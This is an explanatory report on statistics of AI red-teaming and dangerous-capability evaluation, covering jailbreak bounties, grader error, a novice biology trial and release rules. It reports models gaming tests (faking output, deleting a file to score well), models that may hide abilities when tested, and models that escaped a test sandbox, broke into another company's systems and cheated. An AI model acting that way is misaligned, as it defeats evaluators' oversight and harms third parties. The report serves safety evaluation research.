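Suppose a team has 1,000 hours and ten risk areas, exactly one of which has a serious weakness. Finding it takes an average of 500 hours in the right area, and success is equally likely in every hour. If the team spends all its time on one area, it has an 86% chance of finding the weakness if it is there, but only a 10% chance of having picked the right area, so its overall chance is about 9%. If it spends 100 hours on each area, its chance is 18%. The broad search is better because the team doesn't know which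 area has the weakness.

Good threat models can reverse this result. If specialists are 50% sure that the weakness is in biology, spending all 1,000 hours there gives a 43% chance of finding it. The broad search also fails if testers need a long time to learn about an area before they can find anything. For example, if finding the weakness took at least 300 hours, a team that spent 100 hours on each area would find nothing. Anthropic's demonstration resembles this pattern because its successes came late. In the 2026 agent competition, successes came steadily, which is closer to a constant chance per hour.

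Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has become too narrowly focused on flaws in individual models and neglects the software, people and institutions around them. They also note that most testing is in English. They want policy experts, ethicists and subject specialists to work alongside engineers, and they want red teams to question a system at every stage from first idea to retirement. This would help find dangers that nobody had included in a threat model. But with a fixed budget, testing each new area leaves less time for the others, and the rarest failures may need the most time.

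Anthropic and OpenAI chose depth for their weapons bounties, paying mainly for universal jailbreaks in a few subjects. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the greatest risk because one strategy gives an attacker answers to many questions. Counting only universal jailbreaks can hide other serious failures, however. Four people in the demonstration got detailed answers to all eight questions, but only one of them had a jailbreak that Anthropic judged clearly universal, so such a count would have left out the other three.

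### Two errors in searching for failures

Jones and colleagues warn that testers who optimise for failures may find examples of a behaviour that are too rare ever to occur in practice. Testers may also miss real failures, either because they search the wrong kind of input or because the search gets stuck on a fairly good attempt and never reaches the best one.

The rarity of a failure among ordinary requests is better evidence of safety against accidents than against deliberate misuse. If a dangerous answer requires one exact wording out of a trillion, ordinary users will almost certainly never send it. But an attacker who searches as the evaluator did might find it, and could then publish it for others to copy. Some attacks in the 2026 agent competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several developers, so one attacker's discovery can be useful to many others.

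Searching in the wrong place is harder to notice. A team could spend months rewording single messages and never discover that the model gives dangerous help during a long task with software tools. A search can also get stuck in the right place. If testers keep only the changes that bring an answer slightly closer to harm, they may reach a point where no small change brings it any closer, although a completely different approach would succeed. Starting again with different people helps with this, but if they all search the same kind of input, they can still miss failures that occur elsewhere.

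Jones and colleagues do not consider their own forecasts a replacement for search, because the forecasts also depend on assumptions, for example that attackers will not adapt. They suggest that developers could make better decisions by using methods that rest on different assumptions.

### How much a failed search is worth

A failed search is good evidence of safety only if the same search would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model and failed against an acceptable one. Kaur defines two rates:

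- q₁ is the chance that the procedure finds harm in a dangerous model.
- q₀ is the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable model, for instance because the grader makes a mistake or the failure is too minor to matter.

The search fails with probability 1 − q₁ if the model is dangerous and 1 − q₀ if it is acceptable. After n independent searches have all failed, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

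((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

Kaur illustrates this with two hypothetical procedures. Both find harm in 90% of dangerous models, but one finds harm in 10% of acceptable models and the other in 85%. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. The last column of the table shows the effect on an evaluator who starts out 50% sure that the model is dangerous.

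| q₁ | q₀ | Failed searches | Evidence in bits | Odds fall by a factor of | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 3.17 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 | 7.6 | 12% |

Five failed searches using the procedure with a q₀ of 0.85 provide less evidence than one failed search using the procedure with a q₀ of 0.10. Kaur calculates that this single failed search provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark meant to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one.

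Interpreting a red team's results therefore requires knowing its success rate against acceptable models (q₀) as well as dangerous ones (q₁). If a procedure succeeded against 90% of both, a failed search would be no evidence at all. A success multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by q₁/q₀. With q₁ at 0.90, that ratio is 9 when q₀ is 0.10 but only about 1.06 when q₀ is 0.85. In the 2025 agent competition, participants eventually succeeded against every model, so success alone could not separate the stronger models from the weaker ones, and the effort each success took was more informative.

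### Why a campaign counts as one trial

The n in Kaur's formula is the number of independent searches, not the number of requests. An expert who sends 100 requests, each based on the answer to the previous one, has completed one search. For a second search, the evaluator has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each request as a separate search.

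The results of an adversarial search do not estimate how often users would succeed. In later tests of an improved version of its filters, Anthropic recorded 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, with one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Applying the rule of three to those attempts would put the rate of universal jailbreaks below about one in 66,000, but that figure would mean very little because the attempts were not independent draws from any population of requests. Anthropic's own figure of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries likewise describes only how productive the search was.

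Counting people is more reasonable, if they worked separately. None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.6% on the chance that a similar person would find one with similar effort. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants found one. If each person in the bounty had had that same chance of about 0.3%, all 183 would have failed about 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different filters and questions, but it suggests that the lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty is weak evidence that the prototype was harder to break than the demonstration version.

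Several campaigns may also fail for the same reason. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising the testing and hiding its ability throughout, it has at least a 20% chance of passing, however many campaigns the evaluator runs. Kaur uses information theory to make a similar point: if a model follows the same strategy in every test, repeating the tests cannot reveal more than that strategy allows.

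Kaur considers it an open question how quickly the effort required by adaptive search grows as failures become rarer. If that effort grew more slowly than with random sampling, evaluators could test for some dangers that no feasible benchmark could detect.

### Positive controls

An evaluator can estimate q₁ by running the whole procedure several times on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. The model under test cannot provide this estimate, because nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

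A few runs give only a rough estimate of q₁. If the procedure finds the capability in nine campaigns out of ten, the estimate is 0.90, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to above 0.99. If q₀ is 0.10, a later failed search would only halve the odds of danger at the low end of that interval, but would cut them more than a hundredfold at the high end.

The control must also resemble the target model. If the control has no safeguards and the target has several layers, the procedure will succeed much more often on the control, and q₁ will be too high. The same happens if the target can recognise a test and hide its ability but the control cannot. A control built to have an obvious capability cannot show whether testers would find one that appears only in a tiny failure region.

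FAR.AI's comparison included something close to a positive control. The procedure that failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had broken two other frontier models, so incompetent testing alone does not explain its failures. But those two models took little effort to break, which is evidence that the procedure can find easy failures and much weaker evidence that it can find rare ones.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Without a measured q₁, readers can only guess how strongly such a result suggests that none exists.

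Kaur accepts that q₀ is even harder to measure than q₁, because measuring it requires a model known to be acceptable. If the evaluator can establish only an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit in the formula. This errs on the side of caution because it understates the value of a failed search.

### Statistics for testers who adapt

Expert testers seldom decide in advance what they will test or when they will stop, but ordinary statistical tests assume that they do. Someone who checks a conventional significance test after every result and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually get a false positive. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem and tests two opposed hypotheses at the same time.

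- The model's hypothesis is that there is no failure group. Every group of inputs above a set size meets a target score, such as 85% correct.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's way of searching will settle on a group below the target within a set budget of observations.

Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that a failure group exists, while rejecting the auditor's shows only that the model has passed this particular audit. The data may also be too weak to reject either hypothesis.

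The auditor gathers evidence by betting. They start with one unit of imaginary money and, before each observation, choose a group of inputs and bet that the model will do worse on it than the target. The odds are set so that the auditor cannot expect to gain if the model meets the target on every group. In that case, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. An auditor who reaches 20 can therefore reject the hypothesis that the model meets the target on every group, however they chose the inputs and whenever they stopped.

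Suppose the target is 85% and the auditor bets that the model gets only half of a certain group of questions right. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.50/0.15, or 3.33, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. A model that is right 85% of the time would leave the money unchanged on average. If the model alternates between wrong and right answers, starting with a wrong one, the money passes 20 times its starting amount on the seventh question.

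Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 448 science questions, with simulated models that were weak in chemistry. Some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was needed about 15 to 25, while one that had to learn where to look generally needed more. In a test on real data, an AI system extracted social information from medical notes and agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor did not know the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

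Passing an audit is less informative when the auditor is weak. Auditors that sampled evenly across subjects often passed simulated models that had a real weakness, because even sampling was unlikely to find it. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing can certify that a model has no failure groups only if the auditor would eventually find any group that exists, and only as the budget grows without limit. They used automated auditors and left tests with human experts to later work.

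The guarantee also covers only failure groups above a preset minimum size, which was 5% of inputs in the experiments. This is a serious limitation for rare misuse. If one request in a million produces a dangerous answer, a group that contains 5% of all requests, including every dangerous one, would still fail only once in 50,000 requests. That group would meet a target of 85%, so the model's hypothesis would be true and the audit would be right not to reject it. An auditor who writes the test cases may find a smaller group, but cannot easily tell what share of real requests it represents.

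An evaluator could choose a much smaller group size and a stricter target, such as 99.99% safe answers. One failure might then be enough to reject the model's hypothesis. But each safe answer could increase the money bet against the auditor's hypothesis by only about 0.01%, so a pass would take at least 29,956 safe answers in a row, as many as a fixed test needs for a failure rate of one in 10,000. The method reaches conclusions after 20 observations when failures are common within a group, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to show that failures are extremely rare.

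## When a positive result is a false alarm

A test can give a false alarm in two ways. The grader may flag a harmless answer as harmful, or a model may pass a dangerous-capability test without being able to help anyone cause real harm. Rechecking the answers can correct a grader's mistake, but it cannot show whether the test measured the right ability.

### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

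Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times. The grader catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100. In a million answers, the grader will flag all 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so a flagged answer has only about a 1% chance of being harmful.

Doctors know this as the base-rate problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, explains that even a good test can produce many false alarms when a disease is rare. The table shows how accurate the grader in the example would have to be.

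| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | False flags in a million answers | Chance that a flagged answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 91% |

For even half the flags to be true, the grader must flag harmless answers no more often than the model fails.

False flags also distort the measured failure rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a formula equivalent to

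flagged rate = f + (s − f) × true failure rate

Here, s is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In the example, the flagged rate is 1.01%, about 100 times the true failure rate. A model that never failed would have a flagged rate of 1.00%, so an evaluator could hardly tell the two models apart.

Companies also face this problem with ordinary products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated graders at MagicSchool, an education company. As real failures became rare, even a 1% false-positive rate was enough for false alarms to far outnumber them and overwhelm the staff who reviewed the flags.

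### How often safety graders are wrong

Published error rates for safety graders are often far above 1%. The grader chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, had the best balance of the candidates tested, yet it passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. Answers to jailbreaks are unusually hard to grade, even for trained people, because they often come in odd formats or as stories. The benchmark compares each model with a fixed reference so that some of the grader's errors cancel out, and its documentation warns against reading the unsafe-answer rates as precise figures.

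*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against human labels. The researchers attacked four open models with requests from HarmBench and had people label 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but the 22% figure fits its report that the lowest harm scores were the most common.) The researchers then tried four other graders on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

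These figures probably make graders look worse than they are on ordinary answers. The sample included only answers that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged, so it left out the many plain refusals that are easy to grade. It also could not show how many harmful answers that grader had missed. However, people labelled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so the share of flagged answers that would have helped an attacker was probably below 22%.

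Angell and colleagues, who used the same StrongREJECT grader, list grader error as a limitation. The 22% figure does not apply directly to their results, because it comes from different requests and includes several kinds of attack. But they sampled responses many times, which gave false flags many chances to occur. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags.

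Using several graders did not solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. Collecting more flagged answers to each request helped. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being right, one flagged answer is weak evidence of a failure, but ten have about a 92% chance of including a real one. Keeping only the 41 kinds of request that graders handled best also raised average accuracy to 70%. That makes a test more reliable but leaves out harms that are hard to recognise, which may include some of the most serious.

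### Correcting the measured rate

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can work backwards to the true failure rate:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. To estimate s and f, people label a calibration set of answers that the grader has also judged. The paper also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates.

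The correction works best when failures are fairly common. In the example, f is 1% and the true failure rate is 0.01%. Even if people labelled 10,000 harmless answers, the estimate of f would have a typical error of about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the true failure rate, so the corrected rate could easily be negative. Reducing that error to half the true failure rate would take about four million labels. People could measure the failure rate just as precisely without the grader by reading about 40,000 of the model's answers.

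Feng and colleagues use a similar calibration set to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. They raise the standard of proof when the calibration set is small, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model near a preset level, such as 5%. Their main example uses a limit of 25%, with 100 answers labelled by people and 10,000 by the grader. They show that the rarer the failures, the better the grader has to be for this method to beat human labels alone. They also warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

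A weak grader makes any correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality by s − f, where s is the share of real failures it flags and f is the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. This difference is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The correction subtracts f from the share of answers flagged and divides the result by s − f, so a small s − f magnifies errors. For the MLCommons grader, f is 37.9% and s − f is about 0.46. If it flagged 40% of a model's answers, the corrected failure rate would be 4.6%. If f were really 36%, the corrected rate would be 8.4%.

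Reusing a calibration set for a new model reduces the labeling needed but can make the result worse. Lee and colleagues show that reuse is sound if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. In safety tests, the errors also seem to depend on which model wrote the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that one grader was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% accurate on those of a larger Gemma model. Fiedler found an even larger difference on biology questions, where s − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In such cases, applying the same correction to both models can rank the worse one first with high confidence. This could happen when a developer uses old calibration data to compare a new model with its predecessor.

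Another option is to have people check only the flagged answers, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. In the example, they would read about 10,000 answers instead of a million. This removes the false flags, but any harmful answers that the grader missed stay hidden.

### Stricter graders and simpler measures

A stricter grader usually catches more real failures but also wrongly flags more harmless answers. Suppose again that the true failure rate is one in 10,000. A lenient grader that catches half the harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 gives a measured rate of 0.015%. A strict grader that catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100 gives 1.01%, which is 67 times higher for the same model. The lenient grader gives a rate closer to the true one but misses ten times as many harmful answers.

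MLCommons chose to be strict because it considers missed hazards more serious than false flags. MagicSchool made its graders more lenient so that staff could read every flag. It then checked the new settings against a set of severe failures that a grader should always catch.

Changing the cutoff cannot make a grader accurate if it barely distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often one grader would score a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one. The rate was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for chance.

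A cutoff can also change what counts as harm. If Angell and colleagues had lowered their cutoff from 0.75 to 0.5, they would also have counted milder answers, some of which would be real but less serious failures. Failure rates with different cutoffs may therefore describe different things even if neither grader makes a mistake.

Some studies replace the grader with a simpler measure, such as the probability of a fixed sentence or the presence of a key word, both of which Jones and colleagues used. The probability of a fixed sentence takes one pass through the model to calculate, but it leaves out every other phrasing and so can greatly understate the risk. Searching sampled answers for a key word allows for different phrasing but requires many samples. It can also raise false alarms, since a refusal may name the substance it warns about. Neither measure checks whether the instructions as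 a whole would work.

### Passing a test without the dangerous ability

Even a perfect grader can judge only the task in the test. Evaluators cannot ask people to make a weapon or attack a power station to see whether a model helps, so they test written knowledge or a safe part of the task. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend testing skills that are bottlenecks for attackers, are the hardest part of the work, or would let attackers operate on a much larger scale.

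A model can pass a dangerous-capability test without having the capability. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that was supposed to extract hidden text from a file. Without opening the file, it wrote a command and the command's correct output, because the solution had been in its training data. In another test, an AI system that had to reproduce the contents of a file deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score.

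A model can pass a test without having the dangerous capability the test is meant to measure. Gekker and colleagues found that sets of cyberattack tasks included general computer science puzzles, which a model could solve without being useful to an attacker. On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses correctly or eliminates the wrong options gets the same mark as one that understands the subject.

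If a test counts only the final result, a model that completes 90% of a long task and fails at the last step scores zero. That is reasonable if the concern is a model acting alone, but a skilled person might be able to finish the task. Scoring each step separately captures this kind of help, but can exaggerate what the model could do alone. A model that succeeds at each of ten independent steps 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time.

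### Tests that inform mainly in one direction

Critics often say that when a model fails a dangerous-capability test, the result suggests it is safe, but when it passes, the danger remains unclear. If a model passes a biology exam, a sceptic can say that anyone could look up the answers. Evaluators can write questions whose answers are not online, but a model that answers them might still be unable to fix a procedure that fails in a particular laboratory. A model that can help an expert fix the procedure may not help a novice who does not know what to ask. Even if novices succeed with a harmless virus in a professional laboratory, a dangerous virus may be harder to make, and an attacker may lack the laboratory or the materials.

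Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass a test. An evaluator who starts out 10% sure that a model is dangerous would be about 15% sure after a pass and 1.4% sure after a failure. As models improve and nearly all of them pass, a pass becomes even less informative. Evaluators then have to write a harder test, and they could run out of harder tests before they have enough evidence to persuade anyone to accept burdensome precautions.

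Failing a test is reassuring only if the evaluators brought out the model's best performance and an attacker would need the skill they tested. A positive result is less likely to be a false alarm when the test is a cyberattack. When GPT-6 Astra broke into the official version of a web browser, it did almost exactly what an attacker would want, so that result left much less room for doubt than a good score on a biology exam.

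The main reply is to design tests realistic enough that a pass would be alarming. In biology, evaluators could give novices money and a basic laboratory and ask them to make a harmless virus from start to finish, including finding a method and buying the equipment. Half the novices would have an AI model, and half would have only the internet. If far more of the AI group succeeded, few experts would dismiss the result. People would still have to agree on how many successes are too many. Gekker and colleagues advise settling such thresholds while designing a test, since disputes do much more damage after the results are in.

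Realistic tests are also slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes an extreme case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyberattack test had escaped their isolated environment. They broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. The cheating made their test scores unreliable, but the break-in was much stronger evidence of dangerous ability than any score.

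### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the published test closest to this ideal is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

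Participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

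Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. In an analysis planned after the results were known, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small harm to a substantial benefit.

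The trial shows that strong scores on written tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and supplies, and novices may have been unable to spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial by Hong and colleagues does not show that the models gave no help. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. By a standard calculation, raising the chance of detection to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group.

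The trial provides even less evidence about rare successes. If AI enabled one extra novice in 1,000 to finish, a group of 77 would have about a 7% chance of including such a person. Even then, one extra success would be indistinguishable from chance, since five people finished without AI. The average result for mostly inexperienced students also provides little evidence about an unusually skilled or persistent user.

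The trial also does not show how much later models help. The newest models it tested came out in August 2025, shortly before it ended, and Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The participants' work was easier than a real attacker's in that they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project, but harder in that they could not ask other people for help or study outside the sessions.

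### Measuring the distance to harm

In another biology study, novices who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the model group would have.) CSIS compares this result with the laboratory trial to show that helping someone write a plan is different from helping them carry it out.

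CSIS proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm. It compares the actor's skills and resources to a ladder and the harm to a gate, whose height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be. A novice starts with few rungs, while a state may already have laboratories, materials and trained staff. AI can add rungs such as information, computer code or help with failed experiments, but it cannot supply enriched uranium.

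An evaluation should specify the harm, the actor and what the actor already has. It should identify the bottleneck that the model eases, and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required expertise. It should also state which human tasks and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability would help defenders.

The same test result can be a false alarm for one actor and a real warning for another. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models trained on genetic data to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so it is weak evidence that a novice could do anything similar. But a success rate of about 5% is enough for a well-equipped laboratory, because its staff can test each design and discard the failures.

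The ladder is an analogy without units, so evaluators cannot use it to decide how many added rungs are too many. CSIS wants evaluators to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Evaluators can recruit novices and experts for such trials, but they will have to rely largely on judgement about what hostile states already have.

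## The costs of missed failures and false alarms

After testing, a developer has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A missed failure occurs when it releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If it delays or restricts a model that is not dangerous, it has acted on a false alarm.

The victims of an attack would suffer most of the harm from a missed failure. Many would never have used the model or had any say in its release. The developer might face lawsuits and lose customers, but no company could fully compensate the victims of an epidemic.

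A false alarm reduces the developer's sales and denies its users access. Many of those users work to reduce the same dangers. For example, a filter that stops attackers from finding software flaws also stops the people who would fix them. Other users only want to understand a blood test. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update to filters that had been switching users to a less capable model when they asked about symptoms or lab results. In the company's tests, the update cut such switches on biology questions by about 85%.

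False alarms are also easier to notice than missed failures. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Future victims cannot complain before an attack, so a developer that responds mainly to feedback will tend to give their safety too little weight.

### A release rule from expected losses

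Kaur derives a rule for weighing the two mistakes. Let C_FN be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and C_FP the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the evaluator, having seen the test results, thinks the model is dangerous with probability P, the expected loss is P × C_FN from releasing it and (1 − P) × C_FP from delaying it. The evaluator should release the model if the first is no larger than the second:

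P × C_FN ≤ (1 − P) × C_FP

Dividing both sides by (1 − P) × C_FN gives

P / (1 − P) ≤ C_FP / C_FN = 1 / L

Here L is the loss ratio, the cost of a missed failure divided by the cost of a false alarm. The left-hand side is the odds that the model is dangerous, which equal the prior odds O multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result. The rule is therefore to release the model if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O)

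In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the model is dangerous. To justify release, the test result must lower those odds a hundredfold, to a probability of just under 1%. A run with no failures must contain 915 trials to do this for a dangerous failure rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000, and 92,097 for one in 10,000. As before, Kaur compares each rate with half that rate. The largest public test suite that Kaur audited is big enough for the first rate but far too small for the other two.

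The number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of the loss ratio. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of trials, from 9,204 to 18,407. Making the failure ten times rarer multiplies the number of trials by ten. Two people who disagree about whether a catastrophe is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as a delay may therefore agree more closely on the size of the test than two people who disagree about which failure rate to worry about.

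The more discriminating of Kaur's two hypothetical search procedures finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. With this procedure, three independent searches that find no harm would satisfy the same rule.

### Who chooses the numbers

The regulator in Kaur's example sets the loss ratio for society as a whole, but developers make most release decisions, and they bear a larger share of the losses from a delay than from an attack. Suppose a developer would bear all of the losses from a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a missed failure. Its loss ratio would be 10 instead of 100, and for a failure rate of one in 1,000 it would stop after 4,602 clean trials instead of 9,204.

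Kaur wants developers to set their decision criteria before testing and to publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind them, and wants independent bodies to check that the tests are adequate. Publication would let outsiders see whether a developer had chosen a convenient ratio, though it would not show which ratio is right.

The prior matters as much as the loss ratio, because the rule multiplies them. An evaluator who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous needs 9,204 clean trials, but one who starts at 10% needs only 4,813. Below about 1%, the evaluator needs no trials, because the odds of danger are already low enough for the rule to allow release. A developer that is very confident its model is safe could therefore use the rule to justify releasing it untested, even if that confidence was misplaced.

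*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) derives essentially the same rule from signal detection theory, which studies how to set a cutoff when a test makes mistakes. In that theory, the prior is the share of cases that are truly harmful. A doctor can estimate this share for a disease from past patients. But there have been few frontier models, and each new one may differ from its predecessors in the ability being tested, so an evaluator has to rely on earlier results and expert opinion.

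Kaivanto's rule also counts the costs of correct decisions:

likelihood ratio ≤ (1 / O) × (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FN − C_TP)

C_TN is the cost of correctly releasing an acceptable model, and C_TP is the cost of correctly holding back a dangerous one. Kaur's simpler version sets both to zero, although the "acceptable" model in the comparison still fails half as often as the dangerous one. Counting the harm from those failures would make the rule stricter.

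Even a correct precaution has downsides, and taking them into account makes the rule looser. Kaivanto gives the example of phasing out CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Holding back an AI model could likewise send its users to a rival with weaker safeguards.

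Some people refuse to assign a finite cost to a catastrophe. Psychologists call values that people will not trade for anything else "protected values", and in the formula they act as infinite costs. If a missed failure has infinite cost, the required likelihood ratio is zero, and no finite number of clean trials is enough. Assigning infinite cost to lost innovation instead would mean that no evidence of danger could justify a delay. Kaivanto excludes both positions as inconsistent with standard decision theory, but accepts that opposing groups would contest any finite values too.

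Kaivanto also points out that people can use general-purpose models in so many ways, good and bad, that nobody can list all the relevant losses. A rough loss ratio may still be useful. The number of trials depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so a 100-fold error in the ratio changes the size of the test much less than it changes the estimated loss.

### When underestimates cost more than overestimates

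The same imbalance affects how researchers should judge methods for estimating very small probabilities. A method that reports one in a billion when the truth is one in a million could lead to a missed failure, while the opposite error could cause a false alarm. Parulekar and Liu propose a score whose user can choose how much worse the first error is. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is

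∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The integral adds up the error over every probability t between the truth and the estimate. The divisor is smallest when t is near zero, so an estimate that errs toward zero receives a larger penalty. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is exactly zero.

The setting α controls the imbalance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. If we ignore the slight effect of ε, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low equals the penalty for one ten times too high when α is 1.5. It is about 4.8 times as large when α is 2 and 100 times as large when α is 3. A second setting can give extra weight to the rarest events.

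The best method can change with α. Suppose one method is five times too high half the time and five times too low the other half, while another is always ten times too high. At α = 1.5, the first method has less than half the average penalty of the second. At α = 3, its penalty is about ten times larger, because underestimates now account for most of it.

The same effect reversed the ranking of real estimators in Parulekar and Liu's experiments, where Quadratic Logit Decomposition benefited from its tendency to overestimate. They suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risk might prefer such a method, and that users sensitive to false alarms might prefer the less biased one.

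An evaluator who follows this advice should avoid counting the same caution twice. If the estimate is deliberately too high, also applying a high loss ratio makes the release decision stricter than either choice alone would make it.

### How weak tests shift the costs

The quality of a test determines how many false alarms a cautious decision-maker has to accept. Suppose that test scores for dangerous and harmless models follow two bell curves of equal width. Kaivanto measures how well the test separates the two groups as the distance between their average scores, in standard deviations. The table shows the results when a regulator uses Kaivanto's formula to choose the best cutoff for a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds.

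| Distance between the averages | Harmless models held back | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.08% |

With the weakest test, the regulator holds back nearly every model whatever its score, so running the test achieves little. Better tests mainly let the regulator approve far more harmless models, so a developer that wants to release its models under a cautious regulator has a strong interest in them. The share of dangerous models that get through is small with every test and barely changes as the tests improve.

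If a test cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, or if people do not trust it, the decision depends only on the prior probability that a model is dangerous and the harm each kind of error would cause. Kaivanto expects this to polarise debate. People who think missed failures carry even slightly more expected harm than false alarms will want to stop a technology, and people who think the opposite will want no restrictions.

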